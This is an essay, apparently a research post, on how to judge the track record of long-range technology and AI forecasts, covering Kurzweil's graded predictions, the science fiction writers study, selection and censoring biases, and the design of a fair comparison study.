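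Volunteers later graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the same way. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true" and 52% were "false". The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score, judging in 2022 that only 4 of 59 predictions had come true.

| Grader | Predictions | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
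| Kurzweil, first count | For 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 report | For 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | For 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Later volunteers | For 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu | From several books | 59 | 7% |

Luu's 7% and the 86% figure come from different sets of predictions. Luu graded a list from Wikipedia that Kurzweil's business partner had cited in support of the 86%. The list omits some successes, such as a 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and some failures, such as a prediction that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019. Luu thinks a complete list would change the score somewhat but couldn't bring it anywhere near 86%.

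The first four rows come from the same book, so they are easier to compare, but the graders divided its text into 108, 147 or 172 predictions, and the division affects the score. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a hit rate of 50%, or zero if the two statements count as one prediction.

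A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that futurists could inflate their self-assessments by counting successes separately but grouping related failures together. Suppose a futurist makes two bold predictions and draws three further conclusions from each. One prediction and its conclusions all come true, and the other prediction and its conclusions all fail. Counting the four failures as a single mistake gives a score of four out of five, while counting each failure separately gives four out of eight. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil grouped his failures this way.

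Small differences in wording can also change a prediction's grade. Under the grading instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers were to mark a hypothetical prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" as true or weakly true.

Statistical choices can have a similar effect. Of the grades for the 2019 predictions, 12% were "true". Luu objects that this is a share of grades, not predictions. When he averaged the grades for each prediction and rounded to the nearest point on the scale, 3 of the 105 predictions (3%) were "true". But the same procedure reduces the "false" share from 52% to 30%, because an average of many people's grades is rarely at either end of the scale. The 3% is therefore no better than the 12% as an estimate of how many predictions came true. Luu also complains that volunteers skipped some predictions,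 but 24 of the 34 graded all 105, so the gaps probably had little effect.

The best estimate of accuracy for the 2009 predictions is probably between 30% and 42%. This is rough because Armstrong's volunteers gave only about three grades per prediction, 506 in total by Luu's count, and some graders may not have known that a product already existed. But both groups gave far lower scores than Kurzweil gave himself. He is not unusual in grading himself generously. The futurist who reported the breakdown of Kurzweil's grades also rated 88% of his own forecasts correct or essentially correct.

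### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could make this the most important century in history, but critics had told him that people predict the distant future too poorly for such claims to be taken seriously. He therefore commissioned a study of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for fiction, so their fame didn't depend on having made good predictions. Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded the forecasts it found. The table gives the results for forecasts at least 30 years ahead, from *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). The last two columns show how much the results depend on the ambiguous cases and near misses.

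| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the higher figures and called the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. Luu would leave out truly ambiguous forecasts but count near misses as wrong. Arb puts both in one category, so Luu's method would give Asimov a score somewhere between 35% and 44%. The choice of method matters more for small groups of forecasts. On technology alone, Asimov had 11 right, 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous or nearly right, which is 73% by Karnofsky's method and 48% if all eight count as wrong.

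Luu also thinks some of the statements graded "right" aren't forecasts. One is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, so nothing could have proved it wrong. Removing such statements would lower the scores further, though he accepts that the three writers would still do much better than the futurists he graded himself.

Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts. These hit rates therefore show how often the writers were right about what would happen, but very little about how well they predicted the timing.

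The difficulty of the forecasts probably matters more than the near misses. Arb's graders rated 10 of Asimov's 23 correct forecasts as difficult, but only 14 of Clarke's 129 and one of Heinlein's 19. One of Heinlein's correct forecasts was that there would be no time travel. The graders judged difficulty in hindsight, though, and a forecast can seem obvious once it has come true.

A later experiment suggests that a different grader would agree with many of Arb's verdicts, but not all. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions matched ones Arb had graded, and the model gave seven of them the same grade. Its grades were generally harsher. The number of predictions it found in the article also varied from 12 to 17 between runs, so the denominator of a hit rate can depend on who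 or what extracts the predictions.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree most about what these scores imply for AI. Karnofsky argues that if casual guesses by novelists are right 30–50% of the time, careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. Luu doubts that the care helps. He cites a model of AI progress in which the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing is free and unlimited. He argues that if the modellers are guessing at future computing prices, their result is a guess too. The novelists' hit rates can't settle that argument, but they are some evidence that people can say something useful about technology 30 years ahead.

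### Ninety percent of whose code?

Recent forecasts can be just as ambiguous. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The forecast was due by 10 September 2025.

"The code" could mean Anthropic's code, the code of leading technology companies or all the code in the world. Take an invented case in which AI writes 90% of the code at the leading AI companies and 30% everywhere else, and those companies produce 1% of the world's code. The worldwide share is then

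0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 30% ≈ 31%

The forecast counts as correct if it covers only code at AI companies, but it misses by 59 percentage points if it covers code worldwide. The worldwide version almost certainly failed, because most of the world's programmers would have had to hand over nearly all their coding to AI within six months. The forecast could have been right or close for Anthropic, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own count.

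The word "writing" is ambiguous too. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 lines, and programmers then delete 400 of them and add 100 of their own. AI wrote 91% of all the lines produced, but only 86% of the lines in the finished program.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI in general had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". A margin of a year or two is small for a forecast about 2050, but it is two to eight times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast, which is enough to cover almost any miss.

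### Whose forecasts enter the record

Even with perfect grading, a collection of forecasts can mislead if it is more likely to include some people's opinions than others'. People who expect AI soon have more reason to become AI researchers. Suppose 100 students know equally little about AI, and their forecasts of when it will arrive are spread evenly from 0 to 100 years away. If only those who expect it in less than 50 years enter the field, the median forecast is 25 years among the new researchers, compared with 50 among all the students, even though the new researchers know no more about AI than the rest.

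AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates the size of this effect by comparing AGI researchers' forecasts with those of other AI researchers, who expected human-level AI about two decades later. People outside the field expected it several decades later still, but that group was small and hard to define.

AI Impacts treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because researchers may also have good reasons to expect AI sooner. Someone who works on AGI might know something other people don't. But these more optimistic researchers also supply much of the evidence. Of 41 public statements since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them.

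Researchers also differ in how willing they are to speak publicly. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, because the earlier date is more alarming. People also tend to say things they think others don't already believe, which could favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

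Selective recording also biases the data. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet that it would not. The original collection included Kurzweil's forecast but not Kapor's. It also included several forecasts of 70 years from a survey that had apparently offered the answers "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Whoever compiled the data recorded the first answer as a date and ignored the other two.

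AI Impacts gives an example of how a record can mislead even when nobody makes a mistake. Ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. The median of the recorded forecasts is in the 2020s, but the median of all ten people's expectations is 2050.

These publication effects should be weaker in surveys, where people don't need a strong reason to speak. AI Impacts therefore estimates the size of the effects from the gap between surveys and public statements, which is less than a decade. If that gap is added to the gap between groups, AI Impacts' figures imply that a typical public statement by an AGI researcher could predict a date almost three decades earlier than a typical survey answer from another AI researcher.

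These estimates are from 2015 and measure only how forecasts of human-level AI differ from one another, so they can't show which group is closest to the truth. They also don't show that AI forecasts are more biased than forecasts about other technologies. Fusion researchers, too, presumably entered their field because they thought fusion would work, and nobody seems to have measured whether this effect is stronger in AI.

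### What people remember and what graders discard

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting depend on a few chosen examples. People who think such forecasting can work list forecasts that look prescient, and their opponents list embarrassing ones. Both sides could find an example in computer chess. Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer victory was 30 years too early, while Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of one by 2000 came true in 1997.

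Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has a hit rate of 4%, but can still build a reputation on those 20 because hardly anyone will look up the other 480.

A forecaster can honestly build an excellent record by choosing which predictions to make. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly waits for someone to claim something unrealistic and then bets against it. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after that deadline. His record shows that he is good at recognising exaggeration, but not that he could predict a major change before it became likely.

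Luu concludes that people with deep knowledge of a subject predict it better than futurists who apply one big idea to everything, but he acknowledges a selection problem in his comparison. He took the futurists from Wikipedia's list and chose the accurate predictors from memory, where experts whose predictions failed were less likely to come to mind. One of the predictors he chose, the programmer Steve Yegge, was right about half the time. Luu noticed Yegge's accuracy early and says it continued, which reduces the selection problem in Yegge's case.

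Graders then discard some of the remaining forecasts. Luu gave no percentage to Alvin Toffler or John Naisbitt because most of their predictions were too vague, so they avoided a bad score. Discarding forecasts that are hard to check can also change the score a lot. If the 326 forecasts that Mullins' team left unchecked had all been wrong, the study's overall hit rate would have been 20% instead of 35%.

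Lists of failed predictions are the worst case because they leave out the forecasts that succeeded or haven't reached their dates. Suppose that people publish 1,000 forecasts about computers, of which 100 fail, and 50 about AI, of which 40 fail. A list of the failures would make computers seem harder to forecast, even though the failure rate is 10% for computers and 80% for AI. With other numbers, the list could just as easily make AI forecasts look worse than they are.

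Collecting forecasts before their outcomes are known avoids part of this problem, but someone still has to choose which ones to include. One reader of jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* found its list of predictions much more interesting than those on Manifold, perhaps because the list was hand-picked. Interesting forecasts are probably bolder than average, and bold forecasts fail more often.

### Forecasts that aren't due yet

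Only forecasts whose deadlines have passed can be scored, a limitation called censoring. Human-level AI has not arrived, so every forecast of it scored so far counts as a failure, even if the forecasters as a group turn out to be exactly right.

Suppose that in 2010, 100 people each forecast the year of some event. Their dates are spread evenly from 2015 to 2065, and the event will happen in 2040. By 2026, 11 of the 50 years have passed, so about 22 forecasts are due, and all of them are wrong. Yet the median forecast, 2040, is correct. The table compares what a judge would find in 2026 with what the judge would find after the event.

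| | In 2026 | After the event in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts known to be right or wrong | 22 | 100 |
| Too early | 22 | 50 |
| Too late | 0 | 50 |
| Average signed error | At least +5.5 years | 0 |
| Hits under Mullins' 30% rule | None yet | About 40 |

The actual wait is 30 years, so the 30% rule counts a predicted wait of about 23 to 43 years as a hit, which means a date from 2033 to 2053. About 40 of the 100 people predicted a date in that range. The group's hit rate in 2041 is therefore slightly better than the 37% for technology forecasts in Mullins' study, although the same predictions would have scored very badly in 2026.

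The judge in 2026 can't tell this group of forecasts from a much worse one. If the event happened in 2100, the median forecast would be 60 years too early, but in 2026 the judge would still count 22 failed forecasts and no successes.

Failures as a share of all forecasts are more informative than failures as a share of the forecasts that are due. In 2026, 22% of all the forecasts have failed, so the median could still be right. Once more than 50% have failed, the median is certainly too early. More than half of the forecasts from the computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 have already failed, but only 15 of the 95 forecasts Armstrong and Sotala analysed had failed when they wrote. Calculating this share requires the forecasts that aren't due yet, which a list of failures leaves out.

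It also helps to treat the group's answers as a single probability forecast. If 22 of the 100 people named a date by 2026, the group in effect gave the event a 22% chance of happening by then. It didn't happen, so the Brier score is 0.22², or about 0.05, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But a group that expected the event never to happen would have scored a perfect 0, so a good score in 2026 doesn't show that a group will be right about 2040.

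Unfinished deadlines have also limited research on forecasts in other fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on politics and economics for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, none of the 25-year forecasts and only a few of the 10-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. People often cite them as evidence that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but less than that claim had led him to expect. He expected most of the 25-year forecasts to be settled by 2022.

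## What would a fair comparison require?

The deadlines for many of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts have since passed. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, reports that the experts had a Brier score of 0.07 on slow-changing features of world politics. It's hard to tell how good that is, because if about 7.6% of the events happened, someone who gave every event a 7.6% chance would also have scored 0.07.

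To find out whether people forecast AI less accurately than other technologies, a study has to compare forecasts that differ in subject but in little else. The design below mostly uses hit rates, because most old forecasts give only a date.

### Choosing the forecasts

Researchers should choose their sources, and a rule for extracting forecasts from them, before looking up any outcomes. For example, they could take every dated forecast from certain journals, government reports and conference proceedings published between 1970 and 2015. This prevents them from selecting forecasts for being famous or embarrassing. Mullins' study came close. According to Open Philanthropy, it had a publicly registered plan, although the final set of documents differed slightly from the registered one. This method requires a lot of reading and yields few forecasts, especially in AI, where most early publications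 contain no dated forecasts.

Researchers also shouldn't write the questions after the event. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of test questions that other researchers had generated from old news articles. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. They estimate that over 90% of the questions are ones nobody would have asked in advance. News articles mostly report things that happened, so questions based on them tend to leave out things that could have happened but didn't. Similarly, someone in 2026 who tries to imagine what people could have forecast about AI in 2015 will probably think of chatbots, because they know how AI developed.

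Even a complete set of forecasts leaves out technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti consider this a more profound limitation of their military study than the difficulty of judging vague statements. A country that never anticipates a weapon may suffer more than one that expects a weapon too soon. To find these omissions, researchers can list important technologies that did arrive and check whether the original sources mentioned them. This would reveal, for example, if few AI documents from 2010 mentioned anything like large language models, which a hit rate wouldn't show. It is hard, though, to decide which technologies were important without favouring one field.

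### Matching AI with other technologies

Simon's chess forecast was 30 years too early. But in 1995 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a chart of chess programs' ratings since 1965, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Kasparov's level in 1997 (*Forecasting AI Progress*). Simon was predicting ten years ahead with little data, whereas Russell and Norvig were predicting two years ahead with thirty years of data. Comparing either forecast with one about rockets would reveal little about AI unless the rocket forecast had a similar horizon and similar data behind it.

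Horizon alone can create a large difference between groups. Fye and colleagues' hit rates, which Kott and Perconti cite, were about 38% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Suppose these rates apply equally to AI and to other technologies, but 80% of the AI forecasts have short horizons, compared with 20% of the others. The overall hit rates are then

AI: 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 14% ≈ 33%

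other technologies: 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 14% ≈ 19%

AI appears much easier to forecast, although it is exactly as hard as everything else at any given horizon.

A fair comparison would pair each AI forecast with a forecast about another technology that has a similar horizon and was made at about the same time. The date matters because forecasters in 2015 had more data than those in 1965, and because a war or recession can delay many technologies at once.

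A fair comparison should also pair each AI forecast with one that predicts the same type of event, whether a first demonstration, a measured level of performance, or adoption. Kott and Perconti recommend judging whether a technology is ready, because adoption also depends on markets and politics. That suits a study of technical foresight, but someone who wants to know how soon AI will affect jobs also needs adoption forecasts, so a study should score those separately.

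Finally, the forecasters should be of the same type. A forecast by an executive raising money for a robot company should be compared with one by an executive raising money for a rocket company, not one by an academic engineer.

It is less obvious whether to match AI with other kinds of software. In the military study, forecasts about collecting and processing information averaged 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. If the comparison group is mostly hardware, AI may look easy to forecast only because it is software, but a group made up entirely of software can't show whether AI is harder to forecast than technology in general. It is probably best to use both groups and report a result for each.

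Matching forecasts by period, horizon, type of event and type of forecaster leaves few in each group. If each of these has three categories, there are 81 combinations, so 225 forecasts about AI would average fewer than three per combination. Many combinations will also have no forecasts from another field to compare with. The researchers must then either discard forecasts or use a statistical model to adjust for the differences, which requires assumptions about how each difference affects accuracy.

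### Judging without knowing the forecaster

Judges shouldn't know who made a forecast, because they may score a Nobel laureate more leniently than a journalist. They should also decide what would count as a hit before anyone looks up the outcome. Mullins' team used written definitions for this. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten, and a "significant" change meant more than 15%. These definitions are arbitrary, but they are the same for every forecaster and subject.

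A comparison could use generalist or specialist judges. Albright's eight judges assessed forecasts from every field, while in Kott and Perconti's study between four and ten specialists judged each statement. Specialists are more likely to know which technologies exist. But if AI specialists judge only AI forecasts and energy specialists judge only energy forecasts, a strict group of AI judges would make AI forecasters look worse. At least some judges should therefore assess forecasts from both fields.

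Blind judging has limits. Many judges would recognise Simon's chess forecast without his name, and judges can't set aside what they know about ChatGPT when deciding what a 2010 forecast meant by "conversation". Having one team write the criteria and another look up the outcomes would help, but it would mean paying two teams.

The study should also report how often the judges agree, with an allowance for luck. Suppose two judges agree on 85% of forecasts, and each marks 37% as hits. If they were marking at random, they would agree 0.37² + 0.63², or about 53%, of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa is

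kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, is about 0.68 here, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If kappa were much lower for AI forecasts than for forecasts on other subjects, a difference in hit rates could come from the judging.

### A baseline for each subject

A single baseline for every subject isn't enough, because some subjects are much easier to forecast than others. Muehlhauser finds the random-guess baselines in Fye's and Mullins' studies unconvincing. In the Open Philanthropy article, he suggests using either a simple poll of educated people from the time of the forecast or a straight-line extension of the existing trend.

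Accounting for the baseline can change which field's forecasts look better. Mullins' technology forecasts had a hit rate of 37%, compared with 21% for a guess, so they achieved 20% of the possible improvement on their baseline (16 of 79 percentage points). Suppose that AI forecasts had a hit rate of 50%, but extending trends would have scored 45%. The AI forecasts would have achieved only 9% of the possible improvement (5 of 55 points), despite their higher hit rate.

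Nobody can now poll the public of 1967, so a retrospective study will usually have to rely on trends. Later information can easily contaminate trend data too. Paleka and colleagues note that after Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, many databases no longer showed the original figures. They also found that web searches restricted to old dates return pages with newer information. Researchers therefore need the data people had at the time, which may mean going back to printed reports.

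### Keeping the forecasts that aren't due yet

Leaving out unfinished forecasts biases a study. Paleka and colleagues discuss a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The answer could become "no" at any time but couldn't become "yes" before 2026, so a researcher in 2025 who kept only settled questions could include this one only if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be known by the time of the study.

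This rule would exclude many technology forecasts. Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast made in 2016 is a hit if the event happens between 2023 and 2029. Because that window is still open, a study in 2026 would have to leave out every such forecast, including those whose events have already happened.

Survival analysis allows researchers to keep them. Medical researchers developed it for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. They don't know how long those patients will live, but they do know that each has survived at least until now. A forecast can be treated like a patient, with the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait in place of the patient's lifespan. Here are five invented forecasts, each of which predicted an event in ten years:

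| Forecast | What happened | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | Event after 6 years | 0.6 |
| B | Event after 10 years | 1.0 |
| C | No event after 12 years | At least 1.2 |
| D | Event after 15 years | 1.5 |
| E | No event after 20 years | At least 2.0 |

Using only the three settled forecasts, the median ratio is 1.0, and the forecasters look punctual. Survival analysis instead goes through the events in order and calculates what share of the remaining forecasts was still waiting after each one. After A's event, four of the five are still waiting. After B's, three of the remaining four are. C then drops out, because nobody knows what happens to it after 1.2. When D's event happens, only D and E are left, so half of the remaining forecasts are still waiting. The estimated share still waiting is

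4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 30%

The share was 60% until D's event, when it first fell below half, at a ratio of 1.5. The typical event therefore took 50% longer than predicted. Counting only the settled forecasts would have hidden this delay.

The method assumes that forecasts like C will turn out about as well as those the researchers could follow for longer. That may be false if newer forecasts are more cautious than older ones, as they seem to be for human-level AI. This possibility is another reason to match forecasts by date. Survival analysis is also of little use for forecasts of human-level AI, because they all concern one event that hasn't happened, so the estimated share still unfulfilled stays at 100%.

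When forecasters give probabilities for several dates, researchers can score the forecast at each date. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years, 50% within ten and 80% within fifteen, and it happens in year twelve. The squared errors at the three dates are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04. Researchers can calculate a provisional score after five years and update it later. But the three probabilities shouldn't count as independent forecasts, because they all concern the same event.

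### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose the true hit rates are 37% for other technologies, as in Mullins' study, and 50% for AI. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one if none exists. The number of forecasts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.37)² ≈ 225

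The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the hit rates is squared, so halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of forecasts needed.

Judging errors make the difference harder to detect. If judges wrongly mark 10% of hits as misses and 10% of misses as hits, the 37% hit rate will appear as 39.6%, while the 50% rate will stay the same. The study would then need about 355 forecasts per group.

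A more serious problem is that forecasts on the same subject tend to fail together. If batteries improve more slowly than expected, twenty forecasts about electric cars may all be too early, and the twentieth adds little evidence. For subjects with m forecasts each, and a correlation of r between the results of forecasts on the same subject, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

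With 20 forecasts per subject and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the requirement rises from 225 to 1,080 per group. Collecting more forecasts on the same subjects is a poor way to reach it:

| Forecasts per subject | Forecasts needed per group | Subjects needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 5 | 405 | 81 |
| 20 | 1,080 | 54 |
| 100 | 4,680 | 47 |

With a correlation of 0.2, no study with fewer than 45 subjects per group can reach 80% power, however many forecasts it collects.

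The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Hit rates for individual documents in Mullins' study, which ranged from 0% to 100%, imply a correlation of about 0.08 between forecasts from the same document. That would reduce the number required to about 570. But most of those documents cover several subjects, and forecasts about a single subject are probably more strongly correlated.

Mullins' team could settle only 57% of its usable forecasts. At that rate, a study would need to extract about 1,900 forecasts per group to end up with 1,080 settled ones in each. That is a large but possible job for other technologies, but it may be impossible for AI, which may not have 54 subjects that succeed or fail separately. A study of ten AI subjects and ten others, with 20 forecasts on each, would have the equivalent of about 42 independent forecasts per group, so it could reliably detect only differences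 of about 30 percentage points or more.

Modern evaluations don't always adjust for correlations between questions. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024) assume that every question is independent. Its appendix acknowledges that this could make the results look too certain, but suggests that the variety of subjects in its questions somewhat lessens the concern. A set of questions about AI alone would have much less variety.

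### When one surprise decides the result

In 2010, a forecaster could reasonably have counted translation, essay writing, programming and answering questions about history as four subjects. They now largely count as one, because large language models succeeded at all of them. If the models had failed, forecasters who now have a reputation for accuracy might have a reputation for inaccuracy, and vice versa.

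An invented example shows how badly a single decade can mislead. Suppose that 20 events will all happen if a new approach to AI works and none will happen if it doesn't, and that the approach really has a 30% chance of working. Three forecasters give the same probability for every event:

| Forecaster says | Brier score if it works | Brier score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
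| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The forecaster who says 30% is right about the probability and has the best expected score, but one of the other two will be more accurate whether or not the event happens. Someone who wants to top a ranking therefore does better by betting everything on one outcome, a strategy Paleka and colleagues warn about.

Forecasters who expect no change can also look good for a long time. The Samotsvety essay gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Any given decade has about an 82% chance of no pandemic, in which case a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%. Similarly, a study of AI forecasts might have favoured the sceptics if it ended in 2021 and the enthusiasts if it ended in 2023.

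*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns against judging forecasts only after an extreme event, because that rewards people who exaggerate the chance of such events. It recommends checking calibration instead. Following this advice would stop a study from choosing its questions because ChatGPT succeeded. But checking calibration can't solve the problem of the 20 linked events, because either all or none of the events given a 30% chance would happen.

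Giving each subject the same total weight, however many forecasts it has, would help. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests something similar for groups of related events, because duplicating an event otherwise increases its influence on a forecaster's score. The study should also cover several separate periods and report its result with and without forecasts that depended on language models. Excluding those forecasts altogether would be unfair, because forecasters are supposed to allow for surprises. But if the result reverses without them, the original result is mainly evidence about one event.

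### What should human-level AI be compared with?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Other benchmarks are a reasonable class for forecasting a benchmark score, but the class for human-level AI is disputed, and the choice can change the answer more than any detail of the scoring.

One view is that AI is an ordinary technology. Parts of it have followed regular trends, including the cost of computing and the ratings of chess programs. It also needs chips, electricity, money and customers, as other technologies do. Every new technology differs from earlier ones, so if that were enough to set aside the historical record, nobody could learn from it. On this view, a forecast of human-level AI deserves about as much trust as another long-range forecast made by a similar person with a similar method.

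The opposite view is that human-level AI is too unusual for that. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that intelligence is hard to define and measure even in people, and that individual branches of AI could each change the economy as much as an ordinary general-purpose technology. Its closest comparisons are biotechnology and nanotechnology, but it says neither is likely to have such broad effects. AI could also speed up AI research, in which case past rates of progress may be a poor guide. The Samotsvety essay adds that forecasters may not be considering the right possibility, since observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models.

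A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a goal hasn't been reached in n years of trying, and we begin with no idea how likely success is in any one year. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success in the next t years as

chance = t ÷ (n + t + 1)

People have pursued human-level AI without success since 1956. If all 70 of those years count, the chance of reaching it in the next 20 years is 20/91, or 22%. If only the years since 2020 count, because earlier systems were too weak to have had a real chance, n is 6 and the result is 20/27, or 74%. The formula is too crude to support either number, but two sides that agree on it and on all the facts about the past can still differ by more than 50 percentage points, depending on which years they count.

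The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology is stronger for milestones such as translation or driving, because they have clear counterparts in other technologies and many have been settled. For human-level AI, neither side has a track record of forecasts about similar events. Comparing it with fusion power would not help much because, unlike fusion, which has a clear physical goal, human-level AI has no agreed definition. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to the Samotsvety essay, knows of at least five definitions precise enough for a forecasting question.

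The definition also affects the reference class. If human-level AI means a system that passes a set of tests, forecasts of it should be compared with forecasts of first demonstrations. If it means that machines actually do most jobs, the comparison should be with forecasts of adoption, which also depends on laws and customers. A study should therefore publish several reference classes before calculating any results, and report the result for each. The essay similarly recommends handling definitions by asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index, as the think tank CSET did in its report *Future Indices*. That takes more work, and forecasters may find it dull to answer many similar questions.

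### Looking back or waiting

The design described so far is for a retrospective study, which can score twenty-year forecasts now. Its main weakness is that it can't recover information nobody recorded, such as how confident the forecasters were or what other people expected.

A prospective forecasting tournament could collect the data needed for a fair comparison. The same people would give probabilities for AI and for other technologies, with deadlines one, three, five and ten years away. The organisers would write the criteria in advance and poll the public for a baseline. Muehlhauser considers a series of such experiments ideal, but each would take at least ten years to produce long-range results.

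Having the same people answer both sets of questions removes differences in their general ability. The comparison still needs questions on many subjects, because one surprise can affect every AI question. Participants may also leave. The Samotsvety essay describes forecasting as mostly a badly paid hobby that people give up as their careers advance. Prizes may not work for questions about AI that transforms the economy. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth little, so participants have less reason to report their true probability for that outcome.

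*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* is more sceptical, arguing that the long-range forecasts in one tournament read more like opinion polls than forecasts. This objection is fair for questions about the distant future that nobody will live to see settled, but weaker for ten-year questions, because participants know that someone will check their answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress* proposes both kinds of study. The easiest is to take the data from Mullins' 2012 study of technology forecasts, which already includes the outcomes, and separate AI from the rest of computing. This could be done quickly, but the data may contain too few AI forecasts for a clear result. The paper also suggests using another collection of about 1,000 historical technology forecasts. That would be enough for a comparison if half the forecasts were about AI and all were independent, but not if they came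 in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster.

The paper recommends future studies of forecasts five to ten years ahead, preferably with superforecasters. The experts consulted for it rated the importance of tournaments as a method at 2.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.64 for all methods. But they rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress at 4.62, the highest score for any question. Only eight people rated each of these, so the scores are rough.

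The paper also asks whether accuracy on near-term forecasts can show which long-term forecasts to trust before the outcomes are known. It may not, according to the Samotsvety essay, because people who do well on short-range questions may have learned that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that expectation could make their long-term forecasts worse. A tournament could test this by comparing the same people's scores on one-year and ten-year questions. If it started now, the ten-year results would arrive in 2036.
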